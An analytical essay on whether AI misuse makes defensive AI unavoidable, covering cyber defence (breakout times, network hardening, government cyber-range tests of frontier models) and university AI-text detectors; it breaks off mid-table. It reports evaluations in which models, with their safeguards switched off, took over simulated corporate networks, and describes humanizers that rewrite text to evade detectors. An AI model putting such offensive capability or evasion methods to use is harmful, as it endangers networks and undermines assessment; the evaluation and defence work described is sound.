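# Whether misuse of AI makes defensive AI unavoidable, and what follows if it does

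## The argument that misuse makes defensive AI unavoidable

Defensive AI is AI that people use to find, block, test for or respond to abuse. Banks use it to stop fraudulent card payments within milliseconds, and email providers use it to catch phishing, the fake messages that trick people into handing over money or passwords. Both uses are older than today's chatbots and work whether or not the fraudster uses AI. Since ChatGPT made fluent machine-written text widely available in late 2022, people in governments, the security industry and AI policy research have increasingly argued that AI misuse is now so effective that defenders have no acceptable option except to use AI as well.

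AI misuse means that a person uses an AI system to deceive, cheat, attack or harm others. Damage that an AI system does when nobody intended it is a separate problem. In each of the following cases of misuse, there is a possible defence that uses AI and one that doesn't. If a criminal uses a language model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital can buy an AI system that monitors its network for odd behaviour, or it can take the exposed machine off the internet. If a student hands in an essay that a chatbot wrote, the university can run all essays through an AI detector or set a supervised examination instead. If a company's accounts clerk receives a convincing fake invoice, an AI filter might notice that the real supplier never asks for payment this way, or the company could require the clerk to phone the supplier before paying into a new account. If a shopping site receives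 more AI-written reviews in an hour than its staff can read in a week, it can train an AI classifier to pick out the fakes, or it can accept reviews only from people who bought the product.

Disconnecting the machine, holding the exam in a hall, ringing the supplier and checking the purchase are all non-AI defences. They are also structural defences, which remove the opening for abuse, so that it fails or gains the abuser nothing even when nobody recognises it. The network monitor and the essay detector have to detect the abuse when it happens, so their makers have to update them whenever the abuse changes.

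Detection does not always require AI, and AI can contribute to structural defence. A tutor who notices that an essay does not sound like the student who submitted it is detecting possible misuse without AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, that AI could help programmers convert old, flaw-ridden code into more secure forms. Removing a flaw prevents attacks that depend on it, even if nobody is watching for them.

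Detection also risks false positives, in which the defender flags an innocent person, file or payment as abuse. If a university runs 20,000 honest essays through a detector that wrongly flags one in a hundred, it will accuse 200 innocent students, however many cheats it also catches. Replacing the essays with exams in a hall would avoid these false accusations, but every honest student would have to sit the exam.

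### Five premises

Proponents seldom write the argument out in full. Assembled from their various versions, it runs roughly as follows.

Premise 1: AI makes an abuse cheaper, faster or better.

Premise 2: The defences already in place then fail.

Premise 3: Defensive AI works better than those defences.

Premise 4: No non-AI defence works as well at a cost the defender can bear.

Premise 5: Waiting makes things worse, because each defender who adopts leaves the others more exposed.

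Conclusion: Adopting defensive AI is unavoidable.

The claim that AI makes abuse more effective is the best supported, at least in cybersecurity. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that the time between a software flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shrink it further. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, accused the AI company Anthropic of using hints about its unreleased Mythos model to raise its valuation, but still concluded that current models, including open-source ones, are getting very good at finding and exploiting flaws.

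Existing defences do not necessarily fail when AI makes attackers faster and more fluent. Fluent text defeats a defence that relied on the attacker's bad grammar, and speed defeats a company that takes a month to install security fixes, but a machine with no outside connection is about as hard to reach as before. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins is among those who dispute that faster attacks make AI defences necessary. The argument also rests partly on a forecast. When the NCSC announced a national AI defence project in July 2026, it had not yet detected attacks by fully autonomous AI systems, according to Expert Insights' *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate*, but it worried that such attacks could overwhelm traditional defences.

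The argument also depends on which defences are supposed to fail. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) explains why limits on an AI model's training data, outputs and users fall short against attackers who adapt. That is a good reason to expect misuse to continue, but it has no bearing on whether defences such as the hospital's backups still work.

Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers depends on the kind of misuse and the time horizon. A US National Academies panel expects AI to favour attackers in the near term (*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, 2026). Finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it can easily be compressed into fewer steps, whereas a defender must check alerts, coordinate several teams and repair systems without breaking them. The panel sees a possible advantage for defenders in the longer term, because they can see all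 of their own infrastructure and attackers cannot. The outlook for defenders may be worse outside computing. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds defensive AI promising against cyberattacks and harmful digital media, but notes that designing and releasing a bioweapon may be much easier than making and distributing a vaccine.

The argument depends most on premise 4, about non-AI defences, which is also the premise it supports least. Most of the measures that Bengio and colleagues list against AI-enabled cyberattacks need no AI, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, dividing networks into sealed sections and keeping backups offline. Their measures against fake media include public education, disclosure rules and legal liability, as well as detection algorithms. But they find little concrete evidence of how well any of these measures work against AI misuse, so premise 4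 is neither proven nor disproven.

Premise 5 rests on displacement, the shift of an attack from a protected target or method to a less protected one. The NCSC saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, so it expected a divide between systems that keep pace and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. The word "unavoidable" doesn't fit the operators of the more vulnerable systems well, because they may need defensive AI and be unable to get it.

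### Three senses of "unavoidable"

The conclusion that defensive AI is unavoidable can mean at least three things, and proponents switch between them. In the technical sense, only defensive AI works. In the economic sense, other defences work, but the defender cannot afford them. A large platform could hire people to read every post, for example, but doing so would bankrupt it. In the strategic sense, other defences work and are affordable, but choosing them is still irrational given what other defenders have done.

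An invented example shows how adoption can be unavoidable only in the strategic sense. One gang sends ten similar firms 100 fake invoices a month, ten to each. Every firm requires its clerks to phone the supplier before paying into a new account, but clerks sometimes forget. One fake in ten succeeds and costs £1,000, so each firm loses £1,000 a month. An AI filter that stops every fake costs £3,000 a month, so no firm has reason to buy it.

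Now suppose that seven firms buy the filter anyway, perhaps because an insurer insists. The gang sends all its invoices to the remaining three, which lose about £3,300 a month each, so the filter is now cheaper for them. When one of them buys it, the last two lose £5,000 each, and if one of those buys it, the other loses £10,000. In the end all ten firms pay £3,000 a month where each used to lose £1,000. The telephone rule still stops nine fakes in ten, and we can suppose that even the last firm could have absorbed its losses, but buying the filter was its only sensible choice.

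In this example, the pressure explains why the eighth firm buys a filter, but the first firm must have had some other reason. The example also limits the gang to 100 invoices, so it has to choose its targets. If AI makes fake invoices almost free, the gang can send them to every firm all the time, and one firm's filter no longer pushes the fraud onto its neighbours. The low cost of attacks in Premise 1 can therefore weaken the displacement in Premise 5.

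### Who makes the argument

Security vendors make this argument most strongly. Mick Leach, an executive at the email security company Abnormal AI, wrote in the SC Media column *AI vs. AI* that "the only viable path forward is AI defending against AI". He describes a demonstration in which a simple prompt identified a target's suppliers and produced a realistic invoice for $120,000 a month. The email came from a legitimate-looking domain and contained no suspicious link or attachment, so a filter that looks for known threats would have found nothing. Leach's answer is AI that learns how a company's staff normally write and pay. He does not consider checking the invoice by telephone, and the closest he comes to giving a reason is his remark that such AI adds no friction for users.

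Palo Alto Networks, another large security company, uses the slogan "we must fight AI with AI" in *Weaponized Intelligence* and advises customers to bring their security data together and use fewer separate tools. Both companies sell what they recommend, so their texts are evidence of what vendors tell customers, but not of how bad the attacks are or which defences work.

The NCSC has been more measured. ADS's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Richard Horne, told a conference in April 2026 that AI could be a "net positive" for cyber defence if defenders embrace, secure and shape it. In the same speech, Horne dwelt on older failings that AI would expose, such as badly written code and slow patching. The government urged technology firms that day to help build AI-powered defences, Tabahriti (2026) reported for Reuters.

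Two months later Horne and the heads of the partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) issued *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They wrote of attackers' use of AI that "Defenders must do the same". But they put this after five practical actions that an organisation can take without AI, including faster patching, tighter access controls and replacing unsupported systems, and they warned that success would not come from having the most tools.

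The NCSC's own project, Cyber Shield, goes further: "red" AI agents would search for weaknesses in national systems while "blue" ones defend them in real time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the agency's reason is that parts of an attack that once took weeks can now take minutes. The agency also admits to "significant delivery challenges". Overall, the NCSC seems to think AI is necessary in addition to the basics, which is a much weaker claim than the vendors' claim that AI is the only way.

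Some writers make a different version of the argument, likening defensive AI to an immune system. Ali Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, describes models that learn what normal activity looks like, flag deviations and contain threats before people notice them. Nouri argues by elimination that the United States needs AI that fights back, because export controls on chips cannot contain a technology that is easy to copy, and the safeguards that AI companies build into their own models do not bind anyone who uses an open one. But Nouri eliminates only ways of controlling AI and does not consider ordinary protective measures at banks or power stations, so the argument does not establish Premise 4. Nouri also concedes that current tools are not keeping up with AI-generated disinformation, which counts against Premise 3 in that domain, for now.

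Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, belongs on this list only with a qualification. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, argues for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that favour defence without giving central authorities more power. Many of the examples are not AI: air filtering, openly published vaccines, and cryptographic proofs that let people show a fact about themselves without revealing anything else. Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* reports that Buterin has more recently backed AI-assisted formal verification, in which programmers prove mathematically that software does what its specification requires. This is a structural defence built with AI, and it is very different from the monitoring systems that vendors sell.

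Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give the broadest treatment in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They consider how a society can reduce the harm from AI, taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them, and sort the responses by the stage at which they act. Against AI-written phishing, a company can hide its staff's contact details (avoidance), train staff and require a colleague's approval for access to sensitive files (defence), or plant misleading documents for the thief to steal (remedy).

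One of their nine recommendations is "Use Defensive AI," because the most advanced systems are ahead of widely available ones, and defenders who get the advanced systems first could fix flaws before attackers find them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly lists defensive AI alongside public AI literacy and the ability of institutions to recover from disruption. Both sources present defensive AI as useful, but nothing in either implies that it is unavoidable.

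### Dependence, vendor power and foreclosure

Critics and some supporters add three claims about what follows if defensive AI is adopted. The main argument doesn't imply them, since each could be false even if adoption were unavoidable in every sense.

A defender is dependent on a tool if losing it would leave the defender worse protected than before adopting it, or unable to work. Two firms might buy the invoice filter for the same reason. One keeps its telephone rule, so if the filter fails, it has the same protection as before. The other drops the rule, and after a few years no clerk remembers it. Only the second firm is dependent. Their reason for buying the filter doesn't show this, so the evidence has to come from cases in which a defence failed or its supplier withdrew it.

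Vendor power is a supplier's ability to set access, price, terms or the definition of a threat without losing its customers. A necessary product, such as bread, doesn't automatically give its suppliers this power, which depends on how many suppliers there are and whether customers can leave. Customers are locked in when switching would cost them more than the better offer is worth, and Palo Alto Networks' advice to consolidate would presumably raise that cost. However, Schneier notes that a company called Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models, which suggests that supply need not be concentrated.

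A separate worry is who will have access to defensive AI. *The dual-use gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that the "us" AI is supposed to defend includes a three-person startup or a lone software maintainer. Buterin fears a worse outcome, in which someone uses a constant threat to become everyone's protector and then stays dominant permanently.

Foreclosure happens when an alternative disappears, so that even those who want it can no longer get it. Universities that rely on detectors for long enough might give up their exam halls and invigilators, though they might not. The telephone rule would remain available in almost any circumstances, provided suppliers still employ someone to answer. Unlike the other two claims, foreclosure can make Premise 4 true after the fact. If every exam hall had gone, a university would have no other workable defence, and this would look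 like proof that AI misuse had forced it to use detectors, when earlier purchasing decisions had done so.

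## Cybersecurity: does faster attack require AI defence?

Security companies sell AI for three jobs. It can search software for flaws, so that programmers can fix them before anyone exploits them. It can sort the alerts that monitoring tools raise, so that analysts see the serious ones early. And it can act on a live network, such as by cutting off an infected machine or changing a firewall rule. Vendors often group all three under the name "AI defence", but a company might need AI for one of them and not for the others.

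The usual argument that AI defence is necessary is about speed. It applies much more to handling alerts and responding to live attacks than to finding flaws, which can happen months before any attack.

### The 29-minute breakout

Intruders seldom break directly into the machine they want. A ransomware gang, which locks up a victim's files and demands payment, typically starts with one employee's laptop or one stolen password and works towards an administrator's account, which can reach every machine at once. The security company CrowdStrike measures the "breakout time", which is how long criminals take to get from that foothold to another machine or a more powerful account. In 2025 the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. Many companies take longer than that to open an alert, so vendors conclude that attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI can keep up. TechRadar's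 *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* is typical in arguing that defenders must respond with their own AI agents, meaning programs that carry out a chain of steps without a person directing each one.

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, replied to this argument in September 2026 in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*. Attacks have spread faster than people can respond for decades. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins reckons WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time a chatbot takes to answer "hello". Breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT came out, and CrowdStrike gives little evidence that AI caused the later decline.

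Slammer and WannaCry each depended on a particular flaw, so a machine with the right update was safe from them. Worms are therefore not much of a guide to how well defences hold against an AI agent that tries another route when one fails. Hutchins replies that most networks are so badly maintained that the route from a laptop to administrator access hardly varies, and a simple script could follow it. He thinks gangs haven't bothered to write one because they already succeed often enough by hand.

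The defender has to notice the intruder, confirm that the alert is real, decide what to do and finish the clean-up before the intruder spreads from the first compromised machine to others. If clean-up alone takes 30 minutes, the average intruder spreads before it is finished, even when AI sorts the alert instantly. In many organisations the security team needs other departments to agree before anyone disconnects a server or resets a password, and the whole process can take days. Many of the AI products that sort alerts don't shorten that delay.

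The same calculation shows when AI sorting would matter. Suppose a company can clean up in ten minutes, but its analysts need 25 minutes to confirm an alert. It takes 35 minutes and loses to the average intruder. If AI cuts the checking to two minutes, the company takes 12 and beats the intruder. Faster sorting therefore decides the outcome only for organisations that already clean up quickly, which are presumably the better-run ones.

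### Stopping credential theft without AI

Hutchins would rather design the network so that an intruder's speed hardly matters, and his example is stolen logins. When someone in the IT department logs in remotely to an employee's laptop, Windows can keep a scrambled version of the password, called a hash, in the laptop's memory. Many systems accept the hash in place of the password, so an intruder who controls the laptop can copy the hash and log in elsewhere as the IT department.

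Credential Guard, a Windows feature, keeps login secrets in an isolated environment outside the normal operating system, so an intruder who completely controls a laptop may still have nothing useful to copy.

Companies often set up all their laptops with the same local administrator password, a related weakness that lets an attacker use the password's hash from one laptop to get into the rest. Microsoft's Local Administrator Password Solution gives each machine its own password, so a stolen hash works only on the machine it came from. Network segmentation limits the damage further. Employees' laptops rarely need to connect directly to one another, so a firewall can block those connections regardless of who attempts them.

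These structural defences all work the same way whether the intruder is a person, a script or an AI agent, and whether the attempt takes 27 seconds or a week. Hutchins also sees a role for detection, but without generative AI. Some alerts, including most of those for credential theft, are very rarely false alarms, so the monitoring tool can isolate the laptop and lock the account before anyone reviews the alert. Nearly all such tools can already do this. If the alert is false, an employee loses some working time, and the company can reconnect the laptop afterwards.

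Hutchins (MalwareTech) says ransomware gangs keep succeeding because hardening a network takes time and money and disrupts business, so executives buy monitoring instead. Some buy it mainly to satisfy a cyber insurer. His explanation shows that AI is not technically necessary, but it also lends some support to premise 4, which is partly about cost, though he gives no figures for what hardening would cost a hospital or a mid-sized manufacturer. He also says that every monitoring provider he knows of uses generative AI, so the dispute about alerts is over whether AI should replace analysts and prevention.

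AI that sorts alerts looks useful but not necessary for a company that has done the basic security work. A company with too many ambiguous alerts may need it in the economic sense, because it can't afford enough analysts to review them. But many of those alerts come from weaknesses the company could have fixed, or from tools set to report everything.

### What the newer tests change

Part of Hutchins's case rested on the poor results of the spring's best hacking model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, had run Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview against "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and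 completed 22 steps on average. The network had no defensive tools and nobody defending it. Hutchins calculated that each successful takeover cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000, and remarked that a criminal could hire several people for that.

By December this was out of date. AISI had spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC had reviewed the design. It imitates a firm that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the range, unlike The Last Ones, was built without a deliberate way in. The models started with no login details and had to gain control of the research network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber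 test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

That is about $11 an hour, around a fiftieth of the lowest figure in Hutchins's estimate, and the network was better protected. The two costs were calculated differently, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large, so his argument that people are cheaper than AI no longer holds. AISI also describes the models devising experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. This weakens Hutchins's prediction that defenders would meet only faster versions of familiar attacks.

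The result is much weaker evidence that defenders need AI, because of the test conditions Zorz (2026) lists in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The range ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI was responding to alerts. Even the fastest run lasted over five hours, which would have given a team that noticed the attack some time to act. Breakout time covers only the intruder's first move, so the 5 hours and the 29 minutes aren't directly comparable. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards, and also Credential Guard, because it worked badly with the range's virtual machines. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

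So the test left out the defence that Hutchins puts first, and the network boundary, another defence he relies on, had a gap. Zero Energy therefore does not show whether a network with both in working order would have stopped the models. The automated protection did fail to stop them, which counts to some degree against his trust in automatic tools. The gap in the router also counts against him. If specialists with five months to spend and a government agency checking their design can leave a gap like that, so will an ordinary IT department, and an AI agent can look for it at a cost of $168 a run.

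The models are less dominant on real products. The security company Irregular tests them on actual software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a 39% success rate for Astra on the company's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge that Irregular rates as elite.

Hutchins also wrote that criminals were not adopting AI on any scale. Incident responders saw the same in February 2026. Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security company NCC Group, reported little evidence of AI carrying out attacks in the company's *International AI Safety Report* (2026), although criminals were using it to deceive people. On 24 November, however, the NCSC announced a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, names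 the main tool as Artex, one of several security-testing frameworks that attackers now use for real break-ins. Attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October.

However, the same announcement supports Hutchins on the remedy. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC thought good ordinary practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The tools were also noisy and so easy to detect, although the agency warned that later tools might not be.

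The NCSC responded similarly to Zero Energy a week later. It wrote that the latest models could possibly, perhaps likely, compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic standards, but that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* sets out the advice that followed, which was to take systems off the internet unless they need to be there, replace those that nobody can patch or monitor, use passkeys (logins tied to a device, with no password to steal), and keep tested backups. All of that is possible without AI. The agency also asked for security updates within hours and continuous monitoring, which will be much harder for a small team to do by hand.

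### AI that acts on live systems

The job vendors most want AI agents to do is act on live networks. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026), Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, explains why agents aren't ready for it. He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

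An attacker knows whether an attack has worked by whether the malicious program reports back. Automated systems do well with such a clear signal because they can try again after each failure. A defender often has no such signal. If an AI agent blocks some traffic and nothing bad happens, it may have stopped an intrusion, or there may have been none.

Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker loses very little when an attack fails, but a defender works on live systems, where a patch that breaks remote access or a firewall rule that stops the payroll causes the kind of disruption an attacker might want. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Chismon said that some board members would see little difference between an outage caused by a defender and one caused by an attacker, except that they "can’t shout at an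 attacker over the phone". Because of the risk of such outages, Chismon thinks a human has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

Hutchins disagrees with the vendors about almost everything else but gives nearly the same reasons, and adds that the defender's AI also has to obey the law.

Chismon suggests judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. This test resolves most of the apparent conflict with the automatic quarantine that Hutchins recommends, which no human weighs either. Isolating one laptop after a reliable alert affects one person, follows a fixed rule, and takes a few minutes to undo. Letting an AI agent rewrite firewall rules across a hospital does badly on all five criteria. So an organisation can respond at machine speed in the cases where that is safest, and a fixed rule is enough to do it.

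The NCSC nevertheless wants defenders to use more AI. In AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the two bodies jointly recommend it for hardening systems and detecting threats, among other work. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* quotes the NCSC's Paul Chichester reminding defenders that "Attackers aren’t omnipotent" and urging them to use AI to their own advantage. The official position for now, as summarised in NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, is that AI may greatly improve defence later but makes attacks easier in the near term.

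Cyber Shield, the agency's national programme, is a bet on the later period. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a plan to build AI agents for detection, analysis and response. Besides the red and blue agents already mentioned, Infosecurity Magazine lists agents that run national operations while each organisation keeps control of its own operations, real-time information-sharing, and AI reliable and explainable enough to use on working systems. Computer Weekly reports that the agents would not necessarily need human intervention.

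Chismon says nobody yet knows how to achieve that last ambition safely. The agency is planning a research agenda on it, and he advises organisations to begin with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports, and to keep improving their security by traditional means. This advice is compatible with Cyber Shield if Cyber Shield is research, but the two would conflict if a hospital put off replacing its old servers because it expected Cyber Shield to protect it. The claim that only AI agents can defend a live network is hard to maintain because agents cannot yet be relied on to do so.

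### Finding and fixing flaws

The case that AI is necessary is much stronger for finding software flaws, partly because Chismon's objections have less force there. Testing a suspected flaw gives the AI a clear signal, because the program either misbehaves or it doesn't. Programmers can run the search on a copy of the program, where a mistake harms nobody, and one of them can check the repair before release and take responsibility for it.

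The US defence research agency DARPA tested automated defence in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

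Scoring an AI system on planted flaws is easier than finding real ones, so it is useful to also look at Google's AI agent Big Sleep, which has found a real one. Google said in July 2025 that Big Sleep, with help from the company's threat analysts, had found a flaw in the database software SQLite that only attackers knew about, in time to prevent its use. SQLite runs inside most phones and web browsers.

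The evidence from Project Glasswing is more ambiguous. In this project, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations from April 2026 so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Defenders mostly need help finding flaws, although proof that a flaw is exploitable helps programmers decide what to fix first.

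The number of fixes has grown enormously since then. The NCSC's Richard Horne said in early November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. He credited AI with speeding up both the finding and the fixing, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*. Those totals presumably include many flaws that people found without AI. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, describes the same pattern in internet-connected devices, some of them in critical infrastructure.

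The argument for necessity is that attackers can use AI to search the same software and will eventually find whatever flaws it can find. Defenders have to find those flaws first, and there are too few human experts to search that much code that quickly. A commentary published by RUSI, the British defence think tank, concludes that human experts cannot simply substitute for the technology, so access to it will become necessary to meet the new baseline for defence. This argument is stronger than the one about breakout times, because no rule or firewall setting can find these flaws. It is still a claim about cost and scale, because people can find most of them given enough time.

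The need to search source code with AI falls on the organisations that write the software. A dentist's surgery that runs a standard operating system has no use for an AI that reads source code, and benefits from the makers' search when the next update arrives. Companies that write some of their own software need to search that part themselves.

Most other organisations have the opposite problem of too many fixes. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has warned organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. Someone has to test each update against the organisation's other systems, find a time to install it, and repair whatever it breaks. If an IT team can handle 40 updates a month and 100 arrive, the backlog grows by 60 a month, and finding flaws faster makes it grow faster. Meanwhile,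 each published fix gives attackers a hint about where the flaw was.

In an August letter quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, warned finance ministers that more flaws and faster patching could themselves cause operational trouble if testing and recovery don't adapt. AI could help, for instance by testing updates, but installing them on a live system raises all of Chismon's objections again. An organisation can also remove some of the pressure by taking the system off the internet or by no longer using software it doesn't need.

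### Using AI once and using it all the time

An AI that watches a network protects it only while it is running, so a company must run it continuously and loses that protection if the supplier switches it off. By contrast, when an AI finds a flaw and a programmer repairs it, the repair stays in the software even if nobody uses the AI again.

Most flaw-finding falls somewhere between the two. Programmers keep writing new code, which contains new flaws. Old code needs another search whenever a stronger model appears, because that model may find flaws the last one missed, and attackers will soon have something similar. AISI has estimated that openly available models trail the best ones by four to six months, and on that basis the NCSC expects abilities like those in the Zero Energy test to reach open models during 2027. A software maker therefore never finishes searching, but if it stops, it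 loses protection gradually and keeps the fixes it has already made.

Removing a whole class of flaws is closer to a one-time task. Many serious flaws come from programs that mishandle memory, and some programming languages make most of these errors impossible. A company could use AI to translate an old program into such a language, as Bengio and colleagues suggest, or to help prove that the program meets its specification, as Buterin hopes. Programmers would still have to test the new version, but even a better flaw-finding model couldn't find errors that the language rules out.

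Reducing software flaws does not strictly require AI. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% to 24% of the flaws in its Android phone software over six years, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in safer languages, even though they left most of the old code alone. AI might make it affordable to replace the old code as well. That would help defenders a lot without committing them to buying AI indefinitely.

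### Organisations that cannot keep up

Many organisations cannot do any of this. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organizations": they depend on old software, employ too few security staff and install updates slowly. Some of this is inertia, but some of it was a reasonable gamble. A small firm could assume, often correctly, that no skilled attacker would spend days on it for a modest ransom.

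AI changes the attacker's side of that calculation. With invented numbers, suppose a break-in takes $5,000 of a skilled person's time, one attempt in ten leads to a payment, and the typical payment is $20,000. The attacker would spend $50,000 to earn $20,000, so they leave the firm alone. At $168 an attempt, the same payment costs $1,680 to get, and the firm is now worth attacking even though it has done nothing differently. Murphy and Stone add that AI will let attackers turn new flaws into attacks earlier, so these organisations will need to fix flaws faster than the best defenders do today.

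It doesn't follow that the firm should buy AI. An AI that sorts alerts is little use without someone to act on them, and one that finds flaws is little use to an organisation already behind on its updates. Automatic updates, passkeys, a tested backup and fewer machines on the internet would help, and they cost less than AI. If software makers use AI to find flaws and send out the repairs automatically, a small firm benefits without buying AI itself. Old equipment whose maker no longer issues updates doesn't benefit. A hospital with such a scanner can isolate or replace it, but may not have the money for either.

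## Education: detecting AI use or changing the assessment

A university writes its own assignments, whereas a hospital has little say over how its scanner's software works. When students began handing in essays written by chatbots, universities could either try to detect the essays or set work that a chatbot cannot do for the student. Many tried detection, which leaves teaching unchanged. Turnitin, which licenses its plagiarism checker to more than 16,000 institutions, also sells an AI detector, and Undark (2025) found one Californian college paying $47,000 a year for both.

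### How detectors work

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, and it mostly picks likely ones, so one way to detect AI text is to look for writing that is too predictable. The detector runs the finished essay through a language model and records the probability that the model gave each word. The usual summary is perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If every word had a one-in-four chance of coming next, the perplexity is 4, and less predictable text scores higher. Human writing tends to have higher perplexity than AI text and more "burstiness", meaning that its predictability varies more from one passage to the next. GPTZero, a leading commercial detector, relies on these two measures, according to Epoch AI.

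Detectors can mistake predictable human writing for AI text. In 2023 Liang and colleagues showed that several widely used detectors were strongly biased against non-native English writers, who presumably use more common words and phrases. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes that work and adds that detectors also wrongly flag literature reviews, probably because their style is formulaic.

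Other detectors, such as Pangram and Originality.ai, are trained classifiers. Their makers train a program on many human and AI texts to tell them apart, without specifying what it should look for. Pangram's developers also search for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and retrain it on those, which they say pushes its false positives towards zero.

Every detector produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which an essay counts as AI-written. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer honest students but misses more AI-written essays. According to benchmark figures in *Who Writes What* (2025), one open-source detector wrongly flagged 47% of human texts at a threshold of 0.25 and 1.7% at 0.95.

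Both methods depend on the wording, which a student can change without doing any of the thinking. They can paraphrase the chatbot's essay by hand, ask the chatbot to imitate a particular writer, or paste the essay into a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text so that detectors won't flag it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found that one humanizer, Undetectable AI, reduced the share of long words and academic vocabulary in a text. Both are associated with higher detector scores, though this doesn't prove that the humanizer evades detection by reducing them.

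Detector makers can train on a humanizer's output, and the humanizer's makers can then test their tool against the new detector. The detector makers have the harder job because they have to avoid accusing honest students. The closer the rewritten text comes to ordinary human prose, the more honest essays they would have to flag to catch it.

### How accurate they are now

The best detectors are now very accurate on plain English text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, took 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, such as news stories, novels and product reviews, and had four leading models write a matching text for each. Pangram and GPTZero rarely flagged human writing or missed AI writing. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged about 95% of the human passages at the usual threshold of 0.5, so a university that picks a free tool may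 do far worse. After the economists ran the AI texts through a humanizer called StealthGPT, GPTZero missed around half or more, but Pangram still caught nearly all.

Epoch AI ran a similar test with newer models and the June 2026 versions of the detectors. Its researchers took 495 passages by 99 published authors, all from before ChatGPT, and had each model write on similar topics, once from a simple prompt and once imitating five passages by one of the authors. The detectors caught almost everything the models wrote from the simple prompt. They missed 10% to 18% of the imitations overall, and 24% to 29% of those in scientific writing.

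Karr and colleagues used 642 abstracts of academic papers, about half of them from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots could have written them. They had Gemini 3 Flash polish each abstract or write a new one from the article, and put everything through Undetectable AI. The table gives Pangram's results first, then GPTZero's.

| Test | Human text flagged | Plain AI text missed | Disguised AI text missed |
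|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 0% / 0.7% | 1–3% / 0–3% | few / about half or more (StealthGPT) |
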